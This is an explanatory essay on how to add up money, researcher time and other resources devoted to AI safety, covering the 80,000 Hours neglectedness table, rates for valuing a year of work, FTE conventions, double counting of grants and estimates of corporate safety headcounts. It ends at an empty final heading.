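# Adding up money, researcher time, compute and attention: how total effort on AI safety is measured

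## Why resources are added up, and the table that does it

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and the people who do it work at nonprofits, universities, public institutes and the companies' own laboratories. Measuring the effort AI safety already receives means adding up dollars, years of researchers' work, computing power, permission to study the newest models, and perhaps the attention of politicians and the public. Adding a year of work to a sum of money requires deciding how many dollars the year is worth, so every total contains such a decision, even if it is unstated.

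The total matters because of diminishing returns. People who take up a problem tend to begin with the best opportunities, so an extra dollar or person usually achieves less in a crowded field than in an empty one. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of the career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives childhood vaccination as an example. In the 2000s, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, and others have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

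Neglectedness usually means how few resources a problem receives now, but people also call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more than it gets. For that reason, Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, preferred "uncrowdedness". Neglectedness is part of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, a method for comparing problems as different as malaria and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version and includes the table that converts money, staff and supporters into one score.

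### Three fractions that cancel

Importance, in this version, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on the resources already at work. Each becomes a fraction, and the fractions multiply:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra person or dollar) = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

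The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good that one more person or dollar would do, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

Some invented numbers show it working. Suppose a problem costs the world a billion years of healthy life annually, a doubling of effort would solve 10% of it, and 1,000 people work on it. One more person is an increase of 0.1%. A billion times 10% times 0.1% is 100,000 years of healthy life for each year that the extra person works. (If each doubling achieves the same amount, the next small step achieves about 1.44 times its proportional share of a doubling, so the true figure would be nearer 144,000. The correction is the same for every problem and drops out of comparisons.)

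Cotton-Barratt wrote the same product in calculus. With V for value, s for the share of the problem solved and R for the resource total:

dV/dR = (dV/ds) × (ds ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)

He called the factoring mathematically trivial but defended it, saying the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The last piece is 1/R, where R is the total resources. Other things equal, if the total is ten times as large, each extra unit is worth a tenth as much.

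The product holds whatever the returns look like, but R is informative by itself only if tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows, meaning that each doubling of resources produces the same progress. 80,000 Hours thinks this logarithmic pattern is the most plausible one. Under it, doubling a $1 billion field costs $1 billion and doubling a $10 billion field costs $10 billion, for the same proportional progress if the two problems are equally tractable. 80,000 Hours allows that returns may increase inside organisations, or where fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. The *Neglectedness* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, adds that a nearly untouched problem brings setup costs, which can make the first efforts unproductive. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours definitions give neglectedness more weight than anyone has justified. These are objections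 to relying on R, but anyone who uses the formula still needs to know it.

80,000 Hours leaves open the unit of resources, which could be a year of labor, a dollar, or something else. Any unit can be used, but it has to be the same in all three fractions. Take a field that spends $100 million a year and employs 200 people, where doubling the budget would solve 10% of the problem. An analyst who measures tractability in money and neglectedness in people will conclude that one more person adds 0.5% to resources and so solves 0.05% of the problem. But if that person costs $100,000, the budget grows by only 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem. The mismatch inflates the value of a new recruit fivefold, and the error doesn't show up in the arithmetic because percentages have no units.

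The problem must also be defined the same way throughout. Malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of it, and 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundary. If a count of AI safety researchers leaves out people who work on misuse, the estimate of importance should leave out misuse too.

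### Years of work, years of spending, and intentions

The standard unit for labor is the full-time equivalent, or FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistical offices use for research statistics, defines it as the hours a person or group spends on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A full-time employee who gives 30% of the year to research is 0.3 FTE, and someone who works on research full time for six months is 0.5. The total is the number of full-time researchers plus the FTEs of everyone else. By convention, nobody counts as more than one FTE in a year, even if they work overtime or have several employers.

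A headcount includes each person as one, however little time they contribute. Six professors who each spend 30% of their time on AI safety are a headcount of six but 1.8 full-time equivalents (FTE). The OECD recommends collecting both figures, since counting only people whose main job is research misses the professors, and counting everyone who spends any time on it exaggerates the effort. It also recommends checking whether people below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, contribute enough to include. Neither figure accounts for quality. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, but an FTE count treats them the same if they work the same hours.

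FTEs and budgets are yearly flows, but for some problems the better measure is the stock, meaning everything people have put in so far. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with malaria. Bed nets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on how much money goes into nets within the same two years. A vaccine needs to be invented only once, so the value of more research depends on all the research done so far. AI safety probably includes both kinds of work. Testing each new model is like providing nets, while developing a lasting method for checking what a model is doing would be like inventing a vaccine.

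Counting accumulated effort (the stock) instead of yearly effort (the flow) can change a comparison greatly. If a field's spending has doubled every year, the earlier years add up to about as much as the latest one, so the stock is roughly twice the flow. If a field has spent the same amount every year for fifty years, the stock is fifty times the flow. Two such fields with identical budgets this year differ 25-fold in accumulated effort but get the same score in a yearly table. As a partial remedy, 80,000 Hours suggests asking how long people have worked on a problem, and contrasts nuclear war, where the movement goes back to the 1950s, with the much more recent work on AI risk. Future effort is harder to account for. For problems that will attract far more resources later, 80,000 Hours offers no general method beyond looking at the trend and avoiding extreme scores.

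Effort is direct when a group is consciously trying to solve the problem, and indirect when a group helps by accident, out of self-interest or while working on something adjacent. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing comes from general biomedical research that has other aims. Similarly, an AI company contributes indirectly to safety when it makes its chatbot follow instructions more reliably because customers will pay for that. 80,000 Hours used to count both kinds of effort but found that impractical, and since a rewrite in February 2017 it has counted only direct effort.

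An analyst can leave indirect work out of the total, even when it is most of the useful work, as long as the tractability estimate is also based on direct effort alone. Suppose direct effort on a problem is $100 million a year, indirect effort is $900 million and equally useful, and doubling the whole billion would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct part raises the total by a tenth, which on logarithmic returns solves about 1.4%. So an analyst who counts only direct effort gets 1.4% for $100 million, and one who counts everything gets 10% for $1 billion, or 1% per $100 million. Those are close enough for so rough a method. But someone who takes the 10% from one analysis and the $100 million from the other overstates the return about sevenfold, which makes the field look both neglected and easy.

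### The table and its exchange rates

80,000 Hours turns the size of a field into points as follows.

| Full-time staff | Direct spending per year | Active supporters | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | up to $100,000 | up to 1,000 | 12 |
| 10 | $1 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 | $10 million | 100,000 | 8 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 1 million | 6 |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 10 million | 4 |
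| 100,000 | $10 billion | 100 million | 2 |
| 1 million | $100 billion | 1 billion | 0 |

Despite the name, a high crowdedness score means that a field receives few resources. The scale is logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten, which suits fields that differ greatly in size. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year is spent on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000, or about seven points. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so the scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness can be added.

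In every row, the spending figure is 100,000 times the staff figure and 100 times the supporter figure. The table therefore equates one full-time staff member with $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters, at $100 each. These ratios are exchange rates, though the article does not label them as such or include an argument for them. They may have been chosen mostly because round powers of ten make a tidy table.

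The staff rate does at least agree with the rest of the scoring. The invented problem above has a billion healthy years at stake and 1,000 staff, and doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. It scores 14 for importance, 6 for tractability and 6 for neglectedness, a total of 26. 80,000 Hours separately converts total scores into results, with one extra person saving a million healthy years annually on a problem that scores 28 and 10,000 on one that scores 24. A score of 26 is midway between these and corresponds to 100,000, the same answer as the multiplication gave. If the field were measured by its budget of $100 million instead of its staff, the neglectedness score would still be 6, but the "extra person" would be an extra $100,000. The same total score therefore applies to one extra person and to an extra $100,000, and it can be right for both only if the rate is right.

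If a rate is wrong by some factor, the score moves by twice the base-ten logarithm of that factor. That is 0.6 points for a factor of two, about 0.95 for a factor of three, and exactly 2 for a factor of ten. For example, a field of 500 full-time staff at $100,000 each counts as $50 million and scores 6.6. If $300,000 is the better figure, the field counts as $150 million and scores about 5.65.

A one-point error matters more when the problems being compared have similar scores. 80,000 Hours has a reasonable level of confidence in a difference of 4 points or more (a hundredfold ratio), and regards 3 or less (about 32-fold) as closer to a close call. A threefold error in the rate for a researcher's year cuts a 4-point lead to about 3.05, just above the close-call range, and a tenfold error cuts it to 2. Neither error alone can reverse the order. A rate of $100,000 is therefore probably good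 enough for the table's original purpose, choosing between problems that differ enormously. It is less reliable for tracking smaller changes. A doubling of effort on AI safety within a year is only 0.6 points, so comparing two estimates whose rates differ threefold could hide that doubling or show one that didn't happen.

The exchange rate between money and staff doesn't matter when both problems are measured in the same column. A field with 5,000 staff is ten times the size of one with 500 whatever a year of work is worth, provided the kinds of work are similar. The rate matters when one field's size comes from its grants and another's from its staff count, or when somebody wants to add grants and staff together. The supporter column is riskier. A million active supporters score 6, the same as $100 million, which values each supporter at $100, and it is unclear whether supporters are a resource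 at all. If $100 is a hundred times too high, the score is off by 4 points, as large as the gap that 80,000 Hours requires for confidence.

The table is also old. 80,000 Hours lists the article under Robert Wiblin's name, first published in April 2016 and last updated in October 2019, and most of the text dates from the rewrite that 80,000 Hours (2017) announced. The article is still online, and the current career guide refers readers to it for the technical detail. 80,000 Hours has made small edits since 2019 and acknowledges that the yardsticks are not fully up to date. The rate of $100,000 for a year of work has not changed since 2017. An error also remains in the example for the rule that the column with the lowest score decides. The example gives a 4 to a problem that receives $10 billion a year, but the table gives it a 2, a difference that represents a factor of ten on this scale.

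## Three meanings of "a year of work is worth so many dollars"

The table from 80,000 Hours counts a full-time staff member as $100,000 a year. A figure like that could be what the person costs, how much money an employer would accept instead of the person, or how much money it would take to get the same results. These three amounts can be very different.

Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 a year at a small AI safety nonprofit. The nonprofit would give up $500,000 in donations to keep her. If she left, it would have to spend $1 million on contractors to get the same work. Each sum is an exchange rate between a year of her work and money, and each is the right one for some purpose.

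### Cost, willingness to pay and output

The cost rate is the price of one unit of an input. For this researcher it is $150,000 if the analyst counts only her salary, and more if the analyst includes her share of rent, software and management. These extra costs can be large. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* give total spending of $10.38 million and 31.0 full-time equivalent staff for 2024, or about $335,000 per person, though total spending covers more than the cost of employing people. The same calculation gives about $90,000 for 2016 and $109,000 for 2017, when the article containing the table was new. The table's $100,000 was therefore close to what 80,000 Hours itself spent per person at the time, though the match may not have been intended. An analyst who knows how many people work in a field, but not its budget, can use the cost rate to estimate its spending.

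The willingness-to-pay rate is the largest sum an organisation would give up to have the input. Surveys that ask employers to put a price on their recent hires are meant to measure this rate. The answer is ambiguous unless the employer says whether it includes the salary, because an employer that loses a researcher also saves her salary. Here the $500,000 includes the salary, so the nonprofit would need the $150,000 it saves plus $350,000 in new donations to be as well off without her.

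Donors and job-seekers need this rate when they choose between giving money and supplying people. Suppose a recruitment scheme costs $400,000 for each extra year of work like hers. The nonprofit must also pay the $150,000 salary, which brings the cost to $550,000. That is more than the $500,000 the year is worth, so the donor should give the cash instead. If the researcher leaves for a better-paid job, the nonprofit saves her salary, so her leaving helps it only if she then donates more than $350,000 a year.

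The output rate, which economists call the marginal rate of technical substitution, is how much of one input is needed to replace a unit of another and keep the results the same. Here it is $1 million of contracting for a year of her work, but the rate depends on the substitute, and replacing her with two junior employees might cost a different amount. If nothing could replace her, no sum of money would equal her year of work. This problem arises whenever inputs are useful only in combination. The output rate is the right one for comparing how much two groups achieve. Ten researchers like her achieve as much as $10 million of contracting, although their salaries total $1.5 million.

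The choice of rate changes the measured size of a field. Suppose 100 such researchers work on a problem and the field spends another $20 million a year on other things.

| Rate | One researcher's year | Resource total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $150,000 | $35 million | 6.9 |
| Willingness to pay | $500,000 | $70 million | 6.3 |
| Output | $1 million | $120 million | 5.8 |

80,000 Hours avoids adding staff to money by using whichever column of its table gives the lowest score, because it expects most of the resources to be there. This field scores 7.4 on money and 8 on staff, so 80,000 Hours uses the money score. But comparing the two scores already assumes that a year of work is worth $100,000. At $500,000, the researchers' work is worth $50 million, more than twice the other spending, and 80,000 Hours should have used the staff score.

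The output rate is in principle the best one for judging neglectedness, because further work gets harder as a field achieves more, however little the field paid for its achievements. Any additional work should then also be valued at the output rate. If a donation of $150,000 really can hire another researcher like her, it adds $1 million to a total measured this way.

### When the three rates agree

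A simple model shows how one person's work can have three such different values. Suppose the researcher produces ten units of results a year. Contractors charge $100,000 per unit, so replacing her work costs $1 million. The nonprofit's best other use of money, perhaps a grant to an outside group, yields one unit per $50,000, so $500,000 would make up for losing her work. Her salary is $150,000, or $15,000 per unit.

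With w for her salary, a for the results that one more year of her work adds, b for the results of one more dollar in the best other use, and c for the results of one more dollar on contractors:

cost rate = w

willingness-to-pay rate = a ÷ b

output rate = a ÷ c

The three are equal when a ÷ w = b = c, that is, when the last dollar buys the same results wherever the nonprofit spends it. Contractors are one possible use of money, so b is never smaller than c for an employer that spends well. Such an employer should therefore never be willing to pay more than a replacement would cost, and one that names a higher figure has probably overlooked the option of hiring a replacement.

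If researchers like her were easy to find at $150,000, the nonprofit would move money from grants and contracts into hiring them. Each new researcher would take on a less promising project than the last, while the nonprofit would keep only its best grants and contracts. This might continue until another researcher added five units a year and every other use of money yielded one unit for $30,000. The salary, the willingness to pay and the contractors' bill would then all be $150,000. So the rates are equal if buyers can get as much of each input as they want at its going price and spend their money as effectively as possible.

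Ward and Zinni (2024) describe the same condition for firms in *The composition of labour input*, an OECD working paper. A firm that takes wages as given and minimises its costs hires until another hour of work costs as much as the revenue it brings in. Statisticians rely on this when they use wages to measure productivity, though Ward and Zinni call the assumptions, which include perfect competition and no market frictions, "standard but still unrealistic".

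### Why safety research fails the test

The first condition fails because the nonprofit can't hire as many such researchers as it wants at $150,000. It might not raise the offer even if a year of work is worth $500,000 to it. Suppose it employs ten researchers at $150,000 and needs to offer $200,000 to attract an eleventh. If it then has to pay the other ten the same, the new hire costs $200,000 plus ten raises of $50,000, or $700,000. The nonprofit is better off leaving the post empty, so the gap between salary and value persists.

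Ward and Zinni say pay falls below productivity in ordinary labour markets because some employers have the power to set wages and because workers find it costly to search for better jobs. They cite an estimate that just over 16% of workers in 15 OECD countries were in at least moderately concentrated labour markets in 2019. A field with only a few employers is likely to be more concentrated than most labour markets.

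Some inputs are scarcer than researchers. An outside group usually can't buy deeper access to an unreleased model at any listed price, so that access has no cost rate. The group may still be willing to pay a great deal for it, and may be unable to do the work without it.

Nonprofit salaries can also be low because staff accept less than they could earn elsewhere. If a technology company would pay this researcher $400,000, she is in effect donating $250,000 worth of her time each year. The cost rate of $150,000 is correct for her employer's accounts but leaves out this donation, so a total built from nonprofit budgets understates the effort in fields with many committed, underpaid people.

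When an input's price is a poor guide to its contribution to output, economists can sometimes estimate that contribution directly. The paper *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* treats the stock of past research as an input that firms can't adjust from year to year. The cost of that stock then no longer indicates its contribution, which has to be estimated statistically. Such estimates need data on output, which national statistics supply for whole economies, but nobody has comparable data for AI safety.

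The third difficulty is that results have no price. A software firm can tell roughly from what customers pay whether an engineer is worth her salary, but nobody buys a proof that a model is safe to release. Statisticians have the same problem with much of the research that firms do for themselves. Schreyer (2018), in a talk with the same title as that paper, summarised the convention, which is to value the investment at what it cost. Under that convention, a year of wasted research is worth as much as a successful year with the same budget. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* also describes research outputs as hard to identify and measure, partly because effects can take a long time to appear and can benefit people other than those who did the research.

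Without prices for results, an employer's willingness to pay is a judgement, and it varies with the employer's finances. If the nonprofit received a large gift and funded its best ideas, its next dollar might yield only half as much as before. It would then value the same researcher at $1 million instead of $500,000, though her work hadn't changed. A high figure can therefore mean that people are very productive or that the employer has plenty of money.

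### Average and marginal value

All three rates are about one more or one fewer unit, which economists call the margin. The average value of a researcher is the value of the whole team divided by its size, and it usually differs from the value of adding or losing one researcher.

Suppose the nonprofit would need $8 million to make up for losing all ten researchers, an average of $800,000 each. It would need only $500,000 to make up for losing one, since the remaining nine would drop their least useful projects and take over her most important ones. A donor deciding whether to fund another researcher should therefore use the marginal figure of $500,000. Multiplying that figure by ten to value the whole team would give $5 million, which is $3 million too low.

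A resource total that multiplies a headcount by a marginal rate has the same limitation. It measures the field's size at current rates, not its benefit, just as multiplying a country's bread sales by the price of a loaf gives the size of the market but not what people would pay to avoid having no bread. That is acceptable for neglectedness, which concerns how much one more unit adds to what is there.

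The average cost of a year of work can also differ from the marginal cost. 80,000 Hours spent $1.32 million more in 2024 than in 2023 and added 3.0 full-time equivalents, which is $440,000 per additional person, compared with an average of $335,000. Part of the increase may have gone on raises or advertising, so $440,000 is not the price of a new employee. But dividing a budget by headcount gives an average, which may be a poor estimate of what expansion would cost.

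### How economists turn spending into people

The *Frascati Manual*'s main indicator for a country is gross domestic expenditure on research and development, which covers all the research done in the economy in a given period. The manual covers personnel in a separate chapter. Adding the two measures would count labour twice, because expenditure already includes salaries. Dividing expenditure by personnel gives a cost per person, and the 2015 edition tried to align the two sets of figures.

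Even that division needs care, because the manual's personnel include technicians and support staff as well as researchers. A laboratory that spends $2.5 million and employs five researchers, three technicians and two support staff costs $500,000 per researcher but $250,000 per person. An analyst who multiplies the number of researchers by the $250,000 figure gets half the actual budget.

Economists who want a single measure of research effort often divide spending by a wage. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides US research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired, which the paper uses to test whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth.

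They divided by a wage because wages rise as an economy grows. In the model they tested, new ideas are proportional to spending, so ΔA = αR, where A is the level of productivity, ΔA its yearly increase, R research spending and α a constant. Dividing by A, and both multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives

ΔA ÷ A = (αw ÷ A) × (R ÷ w)

The left side is the growth rate and the last term is the number of effective researchers. Wages grow in step with productivity in this model, so the middle term stays constant and growth depends only on the number of effective researchers. If Bloom and colleagues had divided growth by raw dollars, research would have seemed to become less productive even if each researcher had stayed as productive as ever.

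Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a factor of less than two, so output per effective researcher fell 41-fold. In semiconductors, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. The version they published in 2020 also gives 18-fold for semiconductors, but the figure depends on which spending is counted. Their narrow measure, which weights each firm's budget by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, gives 8-fold overall and 347-fold for Intel alone.

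Suppose spending on AI safety is $120 million a year, half of it on 400 researchers paid $150,000 each and half on computing, offices and contractors. Dividing $120 million by $150,000 gives 800 effective researchers, twice the actual number. If ten years later spending is $240 million and the wage is $225,000, the same calculation gives about 1,067 effective researchers, so effort has grown by a third while spending has doubled.

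The division assumes, among other things, that a dollar of equipment counts as much as a dollar of wages, which is how 400 people became 800. Bloom and colleagues show that this assumption does no harm in the long run in their growth model, but the model describes a whole economy with a stable ratio of capital to output. The result may not hold for a small field whose computing bills change quickly.

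Another meaning is that pay reflects ability. If a field hires the best people first and weaker ones later at lower salaries, the later ones add less to spending and so to measured effort. Bloom and colleagues consider this an advantage. But when pay rises because of a shortage, spending overstates the growth in effort. If the salaries of the same 400 researchers doubled while ordinary graduate incomes stayed flat, payroll would double, and so would the part of measured effort that comes from payroll, even though nobody new had been hired.

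The method also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Some may duplicate one another's work, so Bloom and colleagues also tried raising effort to the power of three quarters. With that adjustment, the 18-fold increase in semiconductor effort becomes less than 9-fold, which is still a steep rise.

The most important limitation for neglectedness is that Bloom and colleagues study changes over time, with effort set to 1 in the starting period. A wage that is consistently a third too low doesn't affect a growth factor, and they got similar results when they replaced graduate incomes with GDP per person. But neglectedness depends on the level of effort. At an average graduate income of, say, $100,000, the invented field has 1,200 effective researchers instead of 800, and the method can't determine which is right. When used to convert money into people, the method reverses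 the cost rate, so it measures how many people the money could have hired, which matches how much they would have achieved only if the three rates agree.

Statistical offices allow for ability differently. They weight the growth in each group's hours of work by the group's share of total pay. Suppose a field has ten senior researchers at $300,000 and ten juniors at $100,000, and hires ten more juniors. The headcount rises by 50%. The juniors' share of payroll goes from 25% to 40%, an average of 32.5%, and their hours double, so the index rises by a factor of 2 to the power 0.325, or 25%. Ward and Zinni cite a study of US growth from 1945 to 1965 in which this adjustment cut the portion of growth that no input explained from 16% to 3%. The method has the same weakness as dividing by a wage, since it assumes that a senior who earns three times as much does three times as much.

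### Choosing the unit

A total in dollars suits grantmakers, who budget in dollars, and can include computing and contractors. But it grows with salaries, so totals from different years need an adjustment for pay. A total in person-years doesn't need that adjustment and makes it easier to compare countries with different wages, but the analyst must either leave out equipment or convert it into equivalent person-years. Either way, if the analyst publishes the money and the people separately, with the rate used to combine them, readers can substitute their own rate.

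A third option is to express spending as a share of some benchmark. The OECD compares countries by research spending as a percentage of GDP, and an analyst could express spending on AI safety as a percentage of all spending on AI research. Currencies and general pay levels then cancel out. The exchange rate between people's time and equipment also cancels out if safety work uses the same mix of the two as the rest of AI research.

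But a share can't replace R in the neglectedness formula. Suppose safety spending rises from $100 million to $150 million while all AI research spending rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. Safety's share falls from 1% to 0.75%, which makes safety look more neglected, but the field has 50% more money and there are probably fewer easy opportunities left for the next dollar. The share is more useful for judging whether safety work is keeping up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

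## Counting grants and headcounts without counting the same money twice

Much of the money that foundations give to AI safety pays for staff, so a list of grants and a list of staff cover much of the same effort. Suppose a foundation gives a nonprofit $1 million, and the nonprofit spends $600,000 of it on four researchers and $400,000 on computing and rent. An analyst who adds the grant to the value of the researchers' work, at $150,000 each, gets $1.6 million, although only $1 million was spent.

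To avoid this, an analyst can start from the money and add only the people whom that money doesn't pay, or start from the people and add only the spending that isn't pay. With G for recorded spending, w for the cost rate, L for all full-time equivalents, P for those whom G already pays, and N for spending on anything other than staff:

total = G + w × (L − P)

total = w × L + N

Both formulas give $1 million here only because w equals what the researchers cost. If w is instead a willingness-to-pay rate of $500,000, the second formula gives $2.4 million, while the first still gives $1 million because it counts the four people only as part of the grant. An analyst who wants to value people at more than they cost therefore has to use the second formula. For AI safety, the first is usually easier because large funders publish many of their grants, but it requires knowing who pays each person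 on the staff list.

An analyst can also count the same money more than twice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That money could appear in the funders' totals, in FAR.AI's announcement, and as the 15 FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) assigns to the organisation.

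### Money that passes through several funders

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers 11 funders, and its rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the first total and $1 billion of the second. The compiler warns that many figures are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in more than one row. For example, Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants.

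Regranting of this kind is probably a small problem in the bulletin. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets its first money from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds SFF; Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors; and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has its own row. But Lightcone Commons expects to give only about $20 million in 2026. Even if all the money from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and Manifund, a platform for small grants, were also counted in other rows, the repeated money would be about $30 million, under 2% of the total.

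Advisers could cause a larger overlap. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on grants, which the donors then fund themselves. Coefficient Giving also directs other people's money, over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. For 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna), plus more from dozens of funders whom Coefficient Giving advises. Money from a donor advised by both organizations could be counted twice. In the worst and least likely case, Coefficient Giving's figure would already include all of Longview's expected $350 million. The 2026 total would then be $1.45 billion, which would move the crowdedness score by about 0.2 points.

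An analyst can avoid double counting by counting each dollar at only one point in the chain, either when it first leaves a donor or when somebody finally spends it. An earlier overview of safety funding, last updated in January 2025, left Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF out of Open Philanthropy's total because it counted that money under LTFF, which passes it on. Joint programmes need the same treatment. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, so an analyst who lists both funders in full counts the $5 million twice.

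### Commitments that last for years

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has since published its own figures. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. Commitments for 2026 are on track to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone. The bulletin's $400 million for 2025 comes from the public grants of two of Coefficient Giving's funds, so it may not cover the same grants as the $351 million.

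Grants are commitments, and grantees often spend them over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A list of 2026 grants shows $138 million for the two, though they would spend about $58 million a year.

If every Coefficient Giving grant lasted two years and paid out evenly, its grantees would have received about $260 million in 2025, the average of the 2024 and 2025 commitments, compared with the $351 million committed in 2025. In 2026 they would receive about $675 million, compared with $1 billion in commitments. Payments are lower than commitments because commitments are growing. If a funder commits the same amount every year, payments from last year's grants make up for the part of this year's grants not yet paid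 out, and the two totals are equal.

The earlier overview smoothed uneven giving with a moving average, in which the newest year counts for 40% and the running average of earlier years for 60%. This keeps a single grant, such as $11 million over five years to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, from making one year look exceptional. But the average also lags behind changes in giving: if grants double every year, it settles at about 57% of the latest year's grants. Spreading each grant evenly over three years would give a similar figure, 58%, so the lag isn't necessarily a mistake when grants last several years.

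Forecasts are weaker evidence than either measure. For Longview's 2026 figure, the bulletin's compiler doubled the increase in its cumulative giving between the end of 2025 and June 2026, from $89 million to $266 million. For the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the compiler guessed $250 million, based on $130 million in grants already announced and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that those causes include life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Even the "AI resilience" part includes natural biological threats and the safety of young users. The foundation's past giving is little help in checking the guess, because it gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024.

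### People who work on safety part of the time

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts staff instead of dollars. It estimates 604 FTEs doing technical research at 67 active organisations and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. That makes roughly 1,100 people, up from about 400 in the same author's count for 2022. For each organisation, the author checked the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

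Some readers thought the guesses were too high, and others thought they were too low. The list gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a member of its staff thought that maybe a quarter of its work concerned risks from advanced AI, which would be about six FTEs. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted 18 technical FTEs there, where the list has 10, and another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the list has 30. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, until a reader noticed and the author replaced both entries with a single one of 30.

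The larger dispute was about people the list leaves out, such as academics who work on safety without calling it that, and many Chinese groups. The author agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Another reader noticed that the author always revised past years' counts upward and inferred that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than the count. That would put the technical total between about 900 and 1,200 and lower the score for technical staff on the 80,000 Hours scale by 0.35 to 0.6 points.

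The estimated growth of 21% a year in technical staff is probably too low, because it uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. This inflates the early years, for example by giving Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Organisations that do both technical and non-technical work may also be counted twice. Epoch AI has 5 FTEs in the technical list and 20 in the non-technical list, which is right only if those are separate parts of its staff.

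Grants, like people, sometimes have to be split between causes. If a grant to an organisation that works on both AI and biological risks is counted in full in both fields, each looks better funded than it is. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding to assign each to one or two causes, and arrived at about $34 million for AI.

### Safety teams inside companies

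AI companies generally don't publish what they spend on safety, so analysts have to estimate it from staff numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for a total of 110. The non-technical list includes nobody from Anthropic. After a reader asked why some companies were included and others weren't, the author said he would add more.

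Other counts are much higher. In her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, eight times as many as in the field-growth lists. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety estimated that over 500 people "in some sense" work on "iterative alignment". Most are on post-training teams, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as the company wants.

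The counts differ mainly in what they include. Post-training also makes a model easier to sell, so most of it counts as indirect effort, which 80,000 Hours leaves out. The difference between 110 and 373 is harder to explain, because Olson's definition of safety work isn't clear from the summary.

The earlier overview of safety funding estimated the cost of these people by multiplying each company's safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. The doubling was based on nonprofit accounts, in which total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. With teams of 5 to 40 people, the method gave about $32 million a year for four companies. At a salary of $300,000, or $600,000 after doubling, 110 people would cost $66 million a year and 373 would cost about $224 million.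 Companies may use far more computing per researcher than nonprofits do, in which case both figures are too low.

### Unpaid and underpaid work

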